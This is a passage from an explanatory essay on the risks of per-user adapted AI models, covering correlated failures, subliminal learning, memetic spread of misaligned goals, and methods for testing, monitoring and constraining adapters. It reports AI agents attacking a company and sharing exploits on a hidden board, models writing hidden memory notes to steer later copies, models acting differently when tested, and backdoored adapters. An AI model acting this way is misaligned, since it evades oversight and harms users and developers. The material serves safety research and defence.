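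| Adds up user by user | 1 in 10,000 |
| One bad copy is enough | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 bad copies must act together | about 9 in 10,000 |

The second row comes from solving $1 - (1-p)^N = P$ for $p$, which gives roughly $P/N$. In the third row, the expected number of bad copies has to reach nearly 900 before a thousand bad copies are as likely as a bad central run. The break-even value of $p$ varies by a factor of almost ten million across the rows, so an estimate of $p$ isn't enough to compare the two approaches without a view about the harm.

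No one has measured $p$ for any of these methods, or $P$ for a central run. The experiments on emergent misalignment report the share of misaligned answers after a run that researchers designed to go wrong, so a figure such as 17–35% isn't the share of ordinary users' runs that would end badly. The majority-voting runs that mixed mathematics with ordinary instructions come closer to measuring $p$, because their training data was innocuous. If a ten-point rise in harmful answers counts as a bad disposition, three of the five models acquired one, so $p$ for that recipe could be above one half. For a single gradient step on a novel, $p$ might be close to zero.

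When each nightly update counts as a run, an assistant that adapts to one user makes 365 runs a year. If each run had an independent 1-in-10-billion chance of going wrong, a million such assistants would have a 3.6% chance of at least one failure within the year. Runs for the same user share most of their data, though, so they won't be independent.

Nor do companies face a straight choice between the two arrangements, since every adaptation run starts from a base model that already came out of a central run. If adaptation never repairs a fault in the base model, the expected number of affected users is

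$$N \left[ P + (1-P) \, p \right]$$

If both probabilities are 1 in 10,000, the total is about 200 instead of 100. Personal adaptation reduces the total only if it removes faults more often than it adds them, which might happen where users correct their assistants carefully.

### Why separate runs might fail together

The correlation $\rho$ in the formula depends on what someone could know before release. Runs are correlated when they share a cause whose effect is still uncertain. If a company knew for certain that its method taught every assistant to flatter, the runs would share no uncertainty about flattery, and $p$ would be high.

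The base model is the most obvious shared cause. If it contains a trait that a little training can strengthen, every run starts equally close to that trait. Research on algorithmic monoculture, the widespread use of one system or of systems with common parts, deals with a similar problem. The central run corresponds to the extreme case described in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), in which many institutions use the same model and its errors become perfectly correlated. Errors should be less correlated across personal adapters, but perhaps not much less. Even different language models fail alike to some degree, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports, on three datasets, that more accurate models make similar mistakes.

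Models adapted from the same starting point don't necessarily fail in the same ways. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested whether systems with common components give the same people bad outcomes. Sharing training data reliably increased this overlap. Sharing a model that was then adapted to different tasks gave mixed results, which depended significantly on the method of adaptation. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) also cites work showing that, for many tasks, several equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for the same individual. Two personal adapters could likewise suit their users equally well but behave differently in other situations.

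The update rule is a second shared cause and could easily be the more important one. In a system that trains on users' reactions, every run gives the judge the same instructions, so an assistant can earn approval for inventing sources wherever a user doesn't check them. A bad learning rate or a faulty judge model would also affect all users.

Runs for similar users fail together. Thousands of students may want homework that looks as if they wrote it themselves, so their adapters will receive much the same signal. Suppose the million users fall into groups of 1,000, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between groups. Replacing $N-1$ in the brackets of the variance formula with 999 gives a standard deviation of about 224 users, compared with 10 for independent runs. A fault would then tend to affect a few hundred people of one kind, such as students, which could make it hard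 to see in an average over all users.

Shared text could matter most for test-time training that resets after each input, because the same text produces much the same run each time. If 5,000 people paste one report into a model that trains as it reads, the report has much the same effect on the model 5,000 times. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes the same danger without weight updates. Many agents might read one popular website or work in one company's code, and a single feature of that environment could make all of them misbehave.

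The correlation would be hard to measure. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how the researcher defines independence and on which models and questions are in the sample. Two students' adapters may look strongly correlated in a sample of all users and nearly independent in a sample of students. An operator needs the first comparison to estimate how many people a fault could reach, and the second to find out whether the update rule adds anything beyond the students' shared wishes.

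Dependence on one system can also do harm when nothing breaks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used the example of employers who all rank job applicants with the same algorithm. The employers can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement, because they all overlook the same good candidates. This is an argument for differences between personal copies, whether or not any copy has a bad disposition.

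### Averaging many adapters

An operator that pools what its adapters learn loses some of the protection of storing them separately. One simple way to pool adapters is to average them, but no one appears to have tested how averaging affects the dispositions of personal adapters.

Write each user's weight change as a part $S$ that all users share and a part $Q_i$ that belongs to user $i$. The average is

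$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i = S + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i$$

Averaging 1,000 adapters shrinks one user's quirk to 0.1% of its original size. If 300 users have taught their assistants to flatter, and this moved the weights in roughly the same direction each time, about 30% of that change remains. If all 1,000 have, nearly all of it remains. Unrelated quirks of similar size partly cancel, leaving a random change about 3% as large as a single quirk, or $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ adapters.

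Averaging therefore protects well against rare faults but not against common ones, which it spreads to people whose own data would never have produced them. A researcher who always asks for criticism would receive 30% of the change towards flattery that the 300 wanted. Sui and colleagues found that 32 shared directions captured more than half of the update energy in new users' adapters, so a large part of what personal adapters learn could survive averaging.

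The operator has to average the corrections, not the two matrices that make up each one. In a rank-one adapter with a single input and output, $A = 1$ and $B = 1$ give the same correction as $A = -1$ and $B = -1$. But the two $A$s average to zero, as do the two $B$s, so the shared correction disappears. Averaging the products $BA$ avoids this, though the result no longer fits into an adapter of the original rank. Compressing it to fit will tend to keep the strongest directions, which are likely to be the shared ones.

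Shrinking a weight change to 0.1% doesn't necessarily shrink its effect on behaviour by the same factor. In OpenAI's experiments with mixed training data, misalignment became visible only when a substantial part of the data was bad, so a diluted fault might never show. But a fault can build up through repeated averaging. If the operator uses the average as the new starting point each month, and the same 300 users keep rewarding flattery, each round could add another 30%. Dividing by $N$ also fails against a user who submits an adapter $N$ times larger than normal, unless the operator limits the size of each contribution.

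### Subliminal learning

Copies can also influence each other when one trains on text that another wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that an unwanted trait can spread this way even if an operator removes all text that expresses it. They called the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

In the basic experiment, researchers use a system prompt to tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves a particular animal, such as cats. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats much more often than before, even though the word never appeared in the lists. Cloud and colleagues found this effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model,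 but not when they started from independent random weights.

Personal copies meet this condition by design because they come from the same base model. Suppose Ana's assistant has learned a bad habit from her and writes a harmless project plan. Ana sends the plan to Ben, and his assistant trains on it overnight along with his other documents. Ana's copy is then the teacher and Ben's is the student.

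A simplified calculation shows why a shared start should matter. Let $\delta$ be the small weight change that gave the teacher its trait. On some unrelated input, let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each weight, measured at the base model. The teacher's output then differs from the base model's by $J\delta$. If the student starts from the base model and takes one gradient step to match the teacher's output, its weights change by

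$$\Delta = \eta \, J^{\top} J \, \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \, \lVert J \delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step can't point against the change that created the trait, and it points partly along that change whenever the teacher's output differs at all from the base model's, whatever the input is about. If the student started from different weights, it would have its own matrix in place of $J^{\top}$, and its step could point against the change. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also assumes, in its account of a single training step, that the two models start with identical matrices. Real fine-tuning takes many steps on sampled words, so the calculation explains the tendency but doesn't predict its strength.

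Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of the shared start is necessary. They used two families of small open models, Pythia (160 million weights) and OLMo (1 billion), which come in versions with different random starting weights or different pretraining data. As a control, they trained students on numbers from a teacher without the animal preference. They counted the runs in which a student was more likely to name the animal than every control student, and measured how much more likely it was than its matching control.

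| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |

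Some transfer occurred in every condition, so it doesn't require a shared base model, but sharing one made the effect much stronger. Two personal copies correspond to the same-model rows.

Starting from the same model mattered less when Tang and colleagues changed the training signal. In a second set of experiments, the student wrote continuations of ordinary web text and trained on the teacher's probabilities for every next token. Preferences passed between different models about as well as between copies of the same one. Ben's assistant wouldn't receive such probabilities from Ana's project plan, but an operator might use them to combine many personal copies into one new model.

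Nief, Fu and colleagues are more sceptical, concluding in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that subliminal learning is a fragile and unreliable way to pass on behaviour. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found that the effect was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A student trained at rank 32 with Qwen's standard prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. However, Tang and colleagues saw transfer with full fine-tuning in a Pythia model, so the effect may not always depend on LoRA.

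Even if Nief and colleagues are right, the effect should still appear in personal adapters. These are LoRA adapters, often at rank 8 or 16, and a commercial assistant probably uses much the same system prompt when it collects training data as when it answers. The amount of data is more reassuring, because Nief and colleagues trained on 10,000 lists of numbers, all from a teacher with the same trait, whereas Ben might receive a few documents a week from Ana's assistant among many from other sources.

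Changing the wording may also help. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites findings that paraphrasing the text or shuffling the numbers destroys the hidden signal. But in some of the small Pythia models, 40–92% of the transfer remained when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only the teacher's number frequencies. Natural text may carry more of the signal than numbers do. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), preferences can pass even between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects, as a person's documents usually do.

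Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, a much less serious matter than deception. The closest evidence on harmful dispositions is in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026). The researchers started with a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences. They collected its answers to questions about itself and trained the original GPT-4.1 on them. The new copy was misaligned slightly more often than the first, mostly in tests where it had to act and less in what it said. Training on answers from the unmodified GPT-4.1 had no similar effect. Unlike lists of numbers, the answers in this experiment described the model, so a careful reader might have noticed something odd about them.

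An operator could create the same route on a much larger scale by training the next base model on everyone's conversations. In the simplified calculation, training on text from many copies moves the student by $\eta \, J^{\top} J$ times the average of their weight changes. Pooling text therefore has much the same effect as averaging adapters. One user's quirk nearly vanishes, but a habit that most copies share passes into the new base model and then to every user.

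### Spread without new weights

A disposition can also pass from copy to copy through text, without any training. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes this in terms from epidemiology, separating the first appearance of a bad strategy from its adoption by other agents and from recovery, when an agent notices the problem and stops. An agent that is very unlikely to invent a harmful shortcut may still be quite likely to follow one it receives as part of an established plan.

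This distinction changes the arithmetic, because $p$ covers only the first appearance. If each affected copy passes the fault on to an average of $R$ others, and $R$ is less than 1, the expected number of affected users becomes

$$\frac{Np}{1-R}$$

The 100 users from the earlier example become 200 if $R$ is 0.5 and 1,000 if $R$ is 0.9. If $R$ is above 1, even a single case can spread the fault to most reachable copies, so $p$ hardly matters.

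Measured rates at which agents pass on bad aims vary widely. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether a model with a misaligned objective would leave something in its memory that led a later session to act on that objective. Across ten models this happened in 58% of runs, ranging from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate fell to 18% when the first session received only bad values and had to work out its own objective. More harmful objectives were also passed on less often. Because the researchers introduced the misalignment themselves, these rates are evidence about $R$ but not about $p$.

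Ordinary interaction can have a milder effect. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), four language models played more than 3,500 games in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. Normal agents showed more antisocial traits after competitive games, especially against malicious opponents, and repeating their system prompt often made this worse. By contrast, Anderson reports that *Mind Viruses* (2026), which tested ideas that propagate themselves among AI agents, found the risks currently easy to mitigate. He adds that realistic spread may be hard to simulate.

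The best-known real case involved OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026. The agents shared exploits on a hidden message board they had set up. At least one agent reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing the same. According to *Interactive Alignment* (2026), an early agent also posted a mistaken idea of how the evaluators graded the task, and later agents accepted it.

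Anderson warns that the strength of this spread is unclear, because an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. If so, some of the apparent contagion was correlated failure, with copies of one model reaching similar conclusions on similar tasks. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, but they need different remedies, since isolating the copies from each other stops contagion but doesn't fix a weakness they all started with. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models with fewer refusals on cybersecurity, so the case provides little evidence of how often this would happen in a normal product.

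Weight updates would make this kind of spread last longer, because an adapter trained on a message board keeps the effect after an operator deletes the board.

### Redwood Research's argument and the replies

Alex Mallen has made the most developed argument that bad goals could spread after a model's release, first in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and then in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*. "Memetic" means that a goal passes between copies of the model as an idea passes between people.

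His example is an AI that sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does something trivial about this, but occasionally it writes a note in a memory that people can't read, to make later copies care more about the issue. Over many rounds, the concern could grow until it motivates copies to act against the developer.

A model may form a dangerous goal only in rare situations, such as an unusually ambitious real-world task, so tests before release are likely to miss it. Most faults this rare stay rare, but a long-term goal might spread, because a copy of the model that has the goal has a reason to pass it on. Mallen thinks this kind of spread requires less capability than scheming that begins in training. A model that schemes from the start has to deceive its developer through most of training and testing, while a model that first forms the goal after release does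 not.

Mallen thinks such spread is still quite unlikely with current models, which are poor at long-term planning and at hiding what they do, but he expects that protection to weaken. He doubts that a company could then rely on earlier releases having gone well, because later models are more capable. As an example of a trait that has already spread during deployment, he cites the period when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. He also doubts that early, clumsy attempts would reveal the problem, because a copy with a long-term goal and no good opportunity to spread it might wait.

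Besides shared text, Mallen mentions weight updates after release as a channel that is still speculative. He says supervised training on text can carry a message from one copy to later ones, but reinforcement learning from people's ratings normally can't, because the ratings determine what the update strengthens, and a model would already have to be gaming its training to send a message that way. On this view, the nightly adapter is a better channel for such messages than a system that learns only from scores.

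Commenters on the AI Alignment Forum copy of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* question whether deployment is more dangerous than training. One argues that the two risks are correlated. If long-term goals were easy to find and rewarding, reinforcement learning would probably have found them first, since it applies stronger selection than a text memory does. A model that finished training without such goals is therefore unlikely to acquire them later. The commenter expects sloppy work and reward hacking to spread before any desire for power.

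The same commenter points out that the longer a process waits to judge results, the fewer rounds it can complete. An operator that updates memories every night gets about 180 rounds in six months, but each round favours whatever helps by the next day. If the operator instead judged each memory by its effect on a six-month project, the process could reward long-term goals but would complete only two rounds a year.

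Mallen replies that he expects dangerous goals to come from ambitious tasks or from the model's reflection on its values, not from selection finding them easily. He also thinks a training exercise and a real project look different to the model. Almost nothing a model does in an exercise matters once the exercise ends, whereas a real project continues and later copies of the model will affect it. A model that wants the project to succeed therefore has an obvious reason to protect its goals from the next update.

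By the end, the commenter agrees that long-term thinking comes more naturally after release. But they still doubt that a text memory could turn a model with fixed weights into a schemer, and think that current models would resist even a deliberate search for such a text. Mallen agrees that a clean result from training lowers the risk, but not enough to make spread the smaller of the two dangers.

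This reassurance depends on fixed weights and readable memories, and personal weight updates remove both. However, separate adapters with resets roughly provide two of the countermeasures Mallen lists: keeping several independent memories and returning regularly to earlier versions.

That protection depends on how well the separation holds. Suppose each of a million separate runs is as likely to form a goal that tries to spread as one central run is to produce a bad model, and that this chance is very small. Such a goal is then about a million times more likely to form somewhere among the separate runs than the central run is to produce a bad model. The separate runs are safer only if the chance that such a goal escapes to the other copies is below about one in a million. If each short run is a thousand times less likely to form such a goal than the central run is to produce a bad model,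 the escape chance can be as high as about one in a thousand.

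## Testing and monitoring thousands of adapted copies

To judge whether many separate training runs are safer than one central run, an operator needs to know how often the separate runs go wrong, which requires testing adapted copies. A popular assistant with personal adapters could have a million slightly different copies, and each could change again the next night.

### What a test of the base model still covers

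How soon a test of the base model goes out of date for its adapted copies depends on how many models there will be, how often they will update and how large the updates will be. Chan (2025) asks about all three in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* and sketches two scenarios. In the first, every Fortune 500 company has a model that learns about its business and updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day across the 500 models. In the second, half of the world's adults have an assistant that keeps learning about their lives, which comes to nearly three billion models. Evaluators could examine each company's model from time to time, but they could not examine most of the personal assistants even once.

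Small updates postpone the problem, but they add up if they keep changing the model in the same direction. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of users who object to a refusal by saying they are security professionals. Some of them are telling the truth. A model that learns from what satisfies users would learn that such objections are usually legitimate. After thousands of exchanges, it would refuse less often, even though nobody had attacked it.

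Safety training is also no longer the last step, because a personal adapter is trained on the user's data afterward. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes current safety methods as having a last-mover advantage, which learning after release removes.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, consider it infeasible to test every copy after every update when systems adapt often and separately for each user. Testing a million users' copies every night on 1,000 prompts each would produce a billion answers to grade. Chan adds that a model might adapt to tests it sees repeatedly, especially if they become part of its training data. An operator can mostly prevent this by testing a duplicate of the adapter and then deleting the duplicate, but that wouldn't help if a copy behaved more cautiously whenever a conversation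 looked like a test.

### How many adapters to sample

Testing a random sample is the obvious economy. If a fraction $f$ of adapters has a fault, and the test always reveals it, the chance that a sample of $n$ adapters includes at least one faulty adapter is $1-(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 95% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

If a fault affects 1% of adapters, the operator has to test 299 randomly chosen adapters to have a 95% chance of including at least one that has it. If the fault affects 0.01%, the operator has to test about 30,000. These numbers barely depend on how many users there are, as long as the sample is a small part of the total.

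Finding no faults in a random sample of 299 adapters does not rule out a fault that affects thousands of users. If just under 1% of a million users' adapters had the fault, almost 10,000 people would be affected, and about one in twenty samples of that size would miss it. The result also applies only until the adapters next update.

Most faults show up only on some prompts, which makes them harder to find. Suppose 1% of adapters have a fault that appears on one prompt in 1,000. The table shows how many adapters the operator must test for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

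| Prompts per adapter | Chance that a faulty adapter shows its fault | Adapters needed | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | about 300,000 | about 300,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | about 3,150 | about 315,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 473 | 473,000 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 314 | 942,000 |

If swapping adapters adds little overhead, the operator learns more per prompt by testing many adapters with a few prompts each. But one bad answer is weak evidence of a problem with the adapter, because the base model occasionally gives bad answers too. The operator would have to test that adapter with many more prompts.

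Runs for similar users can fail together, so sampling by group sometimes helps. Suppose a fault affects half of the adapters in one group of 1,000 students and no others. Finding it with 95% probability takes about 6,000 adapters sampled at random from a million users, but only five from that group. The smaller sample works only if the operator has a reason to suspect the students, because sampling five adapters from each of 1,000 groups would take 5,000, almost as many as the random sample.

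### False alarms

An automatic check that takes little compute might allow screening of every adapter instead of a sample. Suppose 100 of a million adapters are bad, and the check flags 90% of bad adapters and 0.1% of good ones. It would flag 90 bad adapters and about 1,000 good ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

A second, more thorough test can filter out most of the false positives. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, 81 bad adapters and one good one remain flagged. At 1,000 prompts each, testing the 1,090 flagged adapters takes about 1.1 million prompts, compared with a billion for testing every adapter. The second test won't remove false positives that both tests flag because of the same harmless oddities, such as a user writing in dialect.

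Screening every night gives each harmless adapter many chances to be flagged by mistake. If each night's false alarms fell on random users, about 31% of people with harmless adapters would get at least one in a year. An operator that deleted every flagged adapter would regularly erase the personalisation of people whose assistants had nothing wrong with them.

By the same formula as before, the operator has to run a check on about 3,000 adapters known to be good, without a false alarm, to claim with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.1%.

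### Testing the update procedure

Evaluators could test the procedure that produces the copies instead of testing each copy. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose sandboxes in which a learning system goes through long, controlled interactions before release. For personal adapters, evaluators could write a large set of simulated users, including ordinary people, people with one-sided habits and people who deliberately try to corrupt the assistant. They would run the real update code on each simulated user and test the resulting copies at several points. The share of copies that go wrong would be an estimate of $p$, the probability that a copy goes wrong, which had no measured value in the comparison of many runs with one.

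The simulated users have to react to what the assistant writes, because a recorded conversation can't show how a flattering answer changes the user's next question. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider such feedback the more difficult case.

Dennis and colleagues estimated that their nightly adapter would cost $5 per user per night, so a one-night test of 299 simulated users would cost a manageable $1,500 or so. If all 299 copies pass, the operator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such runs go wrong. Simulating a year would cost about $550,000 and take about 125 days of computing, even with a separate graphics card for every user, because each night's run starts from the previous one.

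The estimate measures how often runs go wrong for simulated users, but real people will do things that nobody thought to simulate. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that such forecasts may face the same obstacles as forecasts in dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that studies how a state changes over time. In some of those systems, a tiny difference at the start grows until prediction becomes impossible. If adaptation behaved like that, two nearly identical users could end up with very different assistants.

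Testers also have to decide what to test for. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a case in which training that rewarded a "Nerdy" personality made a model talk about goblins more often, a change no standard safety test would have covered. Automatic graders can miss harmful answers too. Paul trained adapters to prefer harmful answers, and the one with the most training sometimes declined a harmful request and then offered related help that served the same purpose. A small safety classifier passed these answers, and only a larger model, GPT-4o, caught them.

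One technique on Chan's list, metamorphic testing, doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The tester changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the response stays the same. Her example is a self-driving car, which should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. For a personal assistant, the tester could submit the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a competitor's. A copy that has learned to flatter would probably judge the two submissions differently. Chan notes that researchers haven't yet applied metamorphic testing to models that keep learning, and she doesn't expect it to be sufficient.

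### Reading the adapter's weights

An adapter is a small file, so a program can examine it without running the model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look for planted backdoors this way. Their program multiplies out $BA$ for four attention matrices in one layer and computes its singular values, which measure how strongly the change acts along each of its main directions. It then records five numbers for each matrix:

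- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the change
- the share of the total that belongs to the largest singular value
- how evenly the singular values are spread
- whether a few entries of the matrix are unusually large

A backdoor is often a simple rule that links a trigger to a response, so the researchers expected it to concentrate the change in weights in a few directions. A small classifier learned to separate clean from poisoned adapters using twenty numbers per adapter. For each of three base models, it learned from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then correctly classified all 100 new ones, 50 of each kind.

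That is a strong result, but the test was small. Zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%, which would mean up to 58,000 false flags among a million users. The clean adapters were trained on standard datasets rather than users' messages, which may change the weights in more unusual ways. The triggers were also simple, such as the letters "cf", and the attackers did not try to evade the detector. The most informative measure differed between base models, so an operator would need to recalibrate the classifier for each new base model.

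Paul's study comes closer to unintended dispositions because it examined what adapters had learned to prefer. It compared 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, some trained normally, some trained on preferences with the labels swapped, and some built directly from activation differences without training. A classifier perfectly separated normal from altered adapters on a test set of 11. It could also distinguish swapped harmfulness labels from swapped helpfulness labels. The direction of the weight change was much more informative than its size.

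The classifier failed completely on a method it hadn't seen. After learning from adapters with swapped labels, it rated every adapter built from activation differences as healthier than every swapped-label adapter. The built adapters produced incoherent text, so this is an extreme case, but an operator that changed its update method would have to recalibrate the classifier.

Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests (1 would mean identical rankings). Most of this correlation came from the difference between the normal and altered groups, so the score was not a precise measure of severity. Paul also made every altered adapter deliberately, and expects adapters that drift unintentionally to be much harder to recognise. The same would be true of a person's slightly sycophantic assistant trained on a mixed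 inbox.

### Measuring activations

A check on activations costs more than one on weights, but it can tell the operator which trait has changed. The operator runs the same prompts through the base model and the adapted copy, averages the activations at one layer, and measures how far the copy has moved along the persona vector for a trait such as flattery:

$$s = \frac{\left( \bar{h}_{\text{copy}} - \bar{h}_{\text{base}} \right) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

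Here $\bar{h}$ is an average list of activations and $v$ is the persona vector. The copy doesn't have to write an answer, so no answers need grading. The Oxford Martin essay argues for such checks in general. If researchers knew, say, which fifty features implement refusal, they could check those after each batch of updates instead of searching through many prompts, and might see the damage before it showed in behaviour. OpenAI's toxic persona feature is an encouraging example because it rose before any misalignment was visible.

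The method can find only traits for which someone has already computed a vector, and that vector comes from the base model, whose internal representations the adapter may have changed, as in the SaLoRA study by Li and colleagues. Adaptation causes a similar problem for monitors that check conversations as they happen. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a monitor calibrated on the released model may raise alarms about things the adapted copy now handles correctly and miss new kinds of failure.

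Activation monitors are still attractive at scale. Chan notes that they perform about as well as classifiers built from whole language models while using a fraction of the compute, so an operator could leave them running during normal use. Paul also found that the directions that separated adapters in weights and in activations had almost nothing in common. Weight checks and activation checks are therefore unlikely to miss the same adapters, which makes them suitable for a two-stage screen.

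### Limiting the size, rank or layers of an update

Instead of looking for bad adapters, an operator could make it harder for an adapter to go bad. The simplest limit is a cap $c$ on the size of the weight change:

$$\Delta W \leftarrow \Delta W \cdot \min\left( 1, \frac{c}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert} \right)$$

The cap shrinks any change larger than $c$ to size $c$ and keeps its direction. Paul's results give some support for using a cap. Among the eight adapters trained to prefer harmful answers, larger changes almost always went with more harmful compliance. But adapters trained for the same number of steps on swapped helpfulness labels had changes of the same size and did little harm on the same test. A cap tight enough to stop the first group would restrict the second just as much, and would probably remove useful personalisation too.

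Lowering the rank is less promising. Li and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on Alpaca, a public set of harmless instructions, then measured how often each model gave harmful answers to harmful requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 32 | SaLoRA, rank 16 | SaLoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.0 | 23.7 | 31.7 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.0 | 15.7 | 13.8 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
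| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.4 | 11.7 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Mistral, 7B | 47.8 | 82.5 | 71.7 | 31.7 | 36.5 |

With ordinary LoRA, the lower rank was safer for only one of the four models. Protecting particular layers is not an obvious solution either. In an early analysis, Paul found that the signs of altered training were spread evenly across all depths of the network.

Limiting changes in a copy's behaviour may be more useful than limiting changes in its weights. The Oxford Martin essay suggests requiring a copy to stay within a measurable distance of the tested model, and evaluating it again if it drifts too far. That distance could be the KL divergence that Paula and colleagues measured on a fixed set of prompts. But this measure would miss a backdoor, because a copy that misbehaves only after a rare trigger behaves almost identically to the base model on everything else.

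### Projecting updates away from safety directions

The last two columns of the table show a more selective limit, SaLoRA's fixed module, which removes only the directions that the base model uses for harmful prompts. In each adapted layer, the 32 strongest of those directions form the columns of a matrix $U$, and the module multiplies the adapter's output by

$$C = I - U U^{\top}$$

where $I$ leaves its input unchanged. The user's run can't alter $C$. Harmful answers fell sharply for all four models, and Mistral became safer than before fine-tuning. On a set of commonsense questions, SaLoRA was about as accurate as ordinary LoRA or better, so the protection cost little in that test. The harmful prompts in the test came from the same collection as the ones used to compute $U$, which may flatter the method.

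Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, correct an adapter after training instead. They start from the difference between the released model and the pretrained version it had been before its safety training. The main directions of that difference stand in for what safety training taught. The method then splits an adapter's change into four parts, according to whether its inputs and outputs lie along those directions. It keeps the part that matches on both sides and multiplies each other part $b$ by

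$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1 + E_b / E_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad E_{\text{ref}} = E_{\text{match}} + 0.05 \, E_{\text{total}}$$

where $E$ is the sum of a part's squared entries. Suppose the matching part has an energy of 1, the two half-matching parts 1 each, and the part that matches on neither side 7. Then $E_{\text{ref}}$ is 1.5. The half-matching parts shrink to 60% of their size and the unmatched part to about 18%. Finally, the method compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

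They tested this on a harder case than Alpaca, with 1,000 unsafe examples among 20,000. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model didn't refuse and its average score on a test of following detailed instructions, the skill the training was meant to improve.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, harmful requests not refused | Llama 3.2 3B, instruction score | Gemma 3 4B, harmful requests not refused | Gemma 3 4B, instruction score |
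|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.7 | 73.6 | 2.5 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6 | 83.0 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 85.1 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6 | 81.6 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

CSULoRA restored refusals on both models. Llama kept most of what it had learned, and Gemma kept all of what it had learned. SaLoRA did far worse than in its own paper. The comparison gave it 64 safety examples instead of about 300 and used partly harmful training data, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show how much the setting matters. Safe LoRA, an earlier method that also uses the difference between the two versions of the model, worked well on Gemma and failed on Llama.

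The refusal count came from a program that searches for typical refusal phrases, so it can't detect whether an answer was harmful. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues stress that their safety directions are only a proxy and that the method offers no guarantees. The method also needs the model from before safety training, which companies often keep private, though an operator that developed its own model would have it.

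CSULoRA's correction requires no further training, so an operator could apply it after every nightly run to make a safety step the last change to the weights again. But the correction was built to protect refusals, and the training that teaches a chatbot to refuse also teaches it to please the people who rate it. A push towards flattery may well lie along the directions that CSULoRA preserves in full, so a copy could pass every refusal test and still flatter its user.

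### Resets and rollback

An adapted copy can be reset to the base weights without anyone understanding the fault, and the tests of the base model then apply to it again in full. Little is lost if the copy had adapted to only a single input, but a user with a personal adapter loses everything the assistant has learned.

Regular resets limit how many bad copies exist at any moment. Suppose each nightly run has an independent chance $q$ of going bad, the fault then persists, and the operator resets every adapter after $k$ nights. The average share of bad copies is about

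$$\frac{q \, (k + 1)}{2}$$

With a million users and a $q$ of 1 in 100,000, about 1,800 copies are bad on a typical night if copies are reset yearly, and about 155 if they are reset monthly. Monthly resets would also leave less time for small changes to build on each other, a benefit this formula doesn't include.

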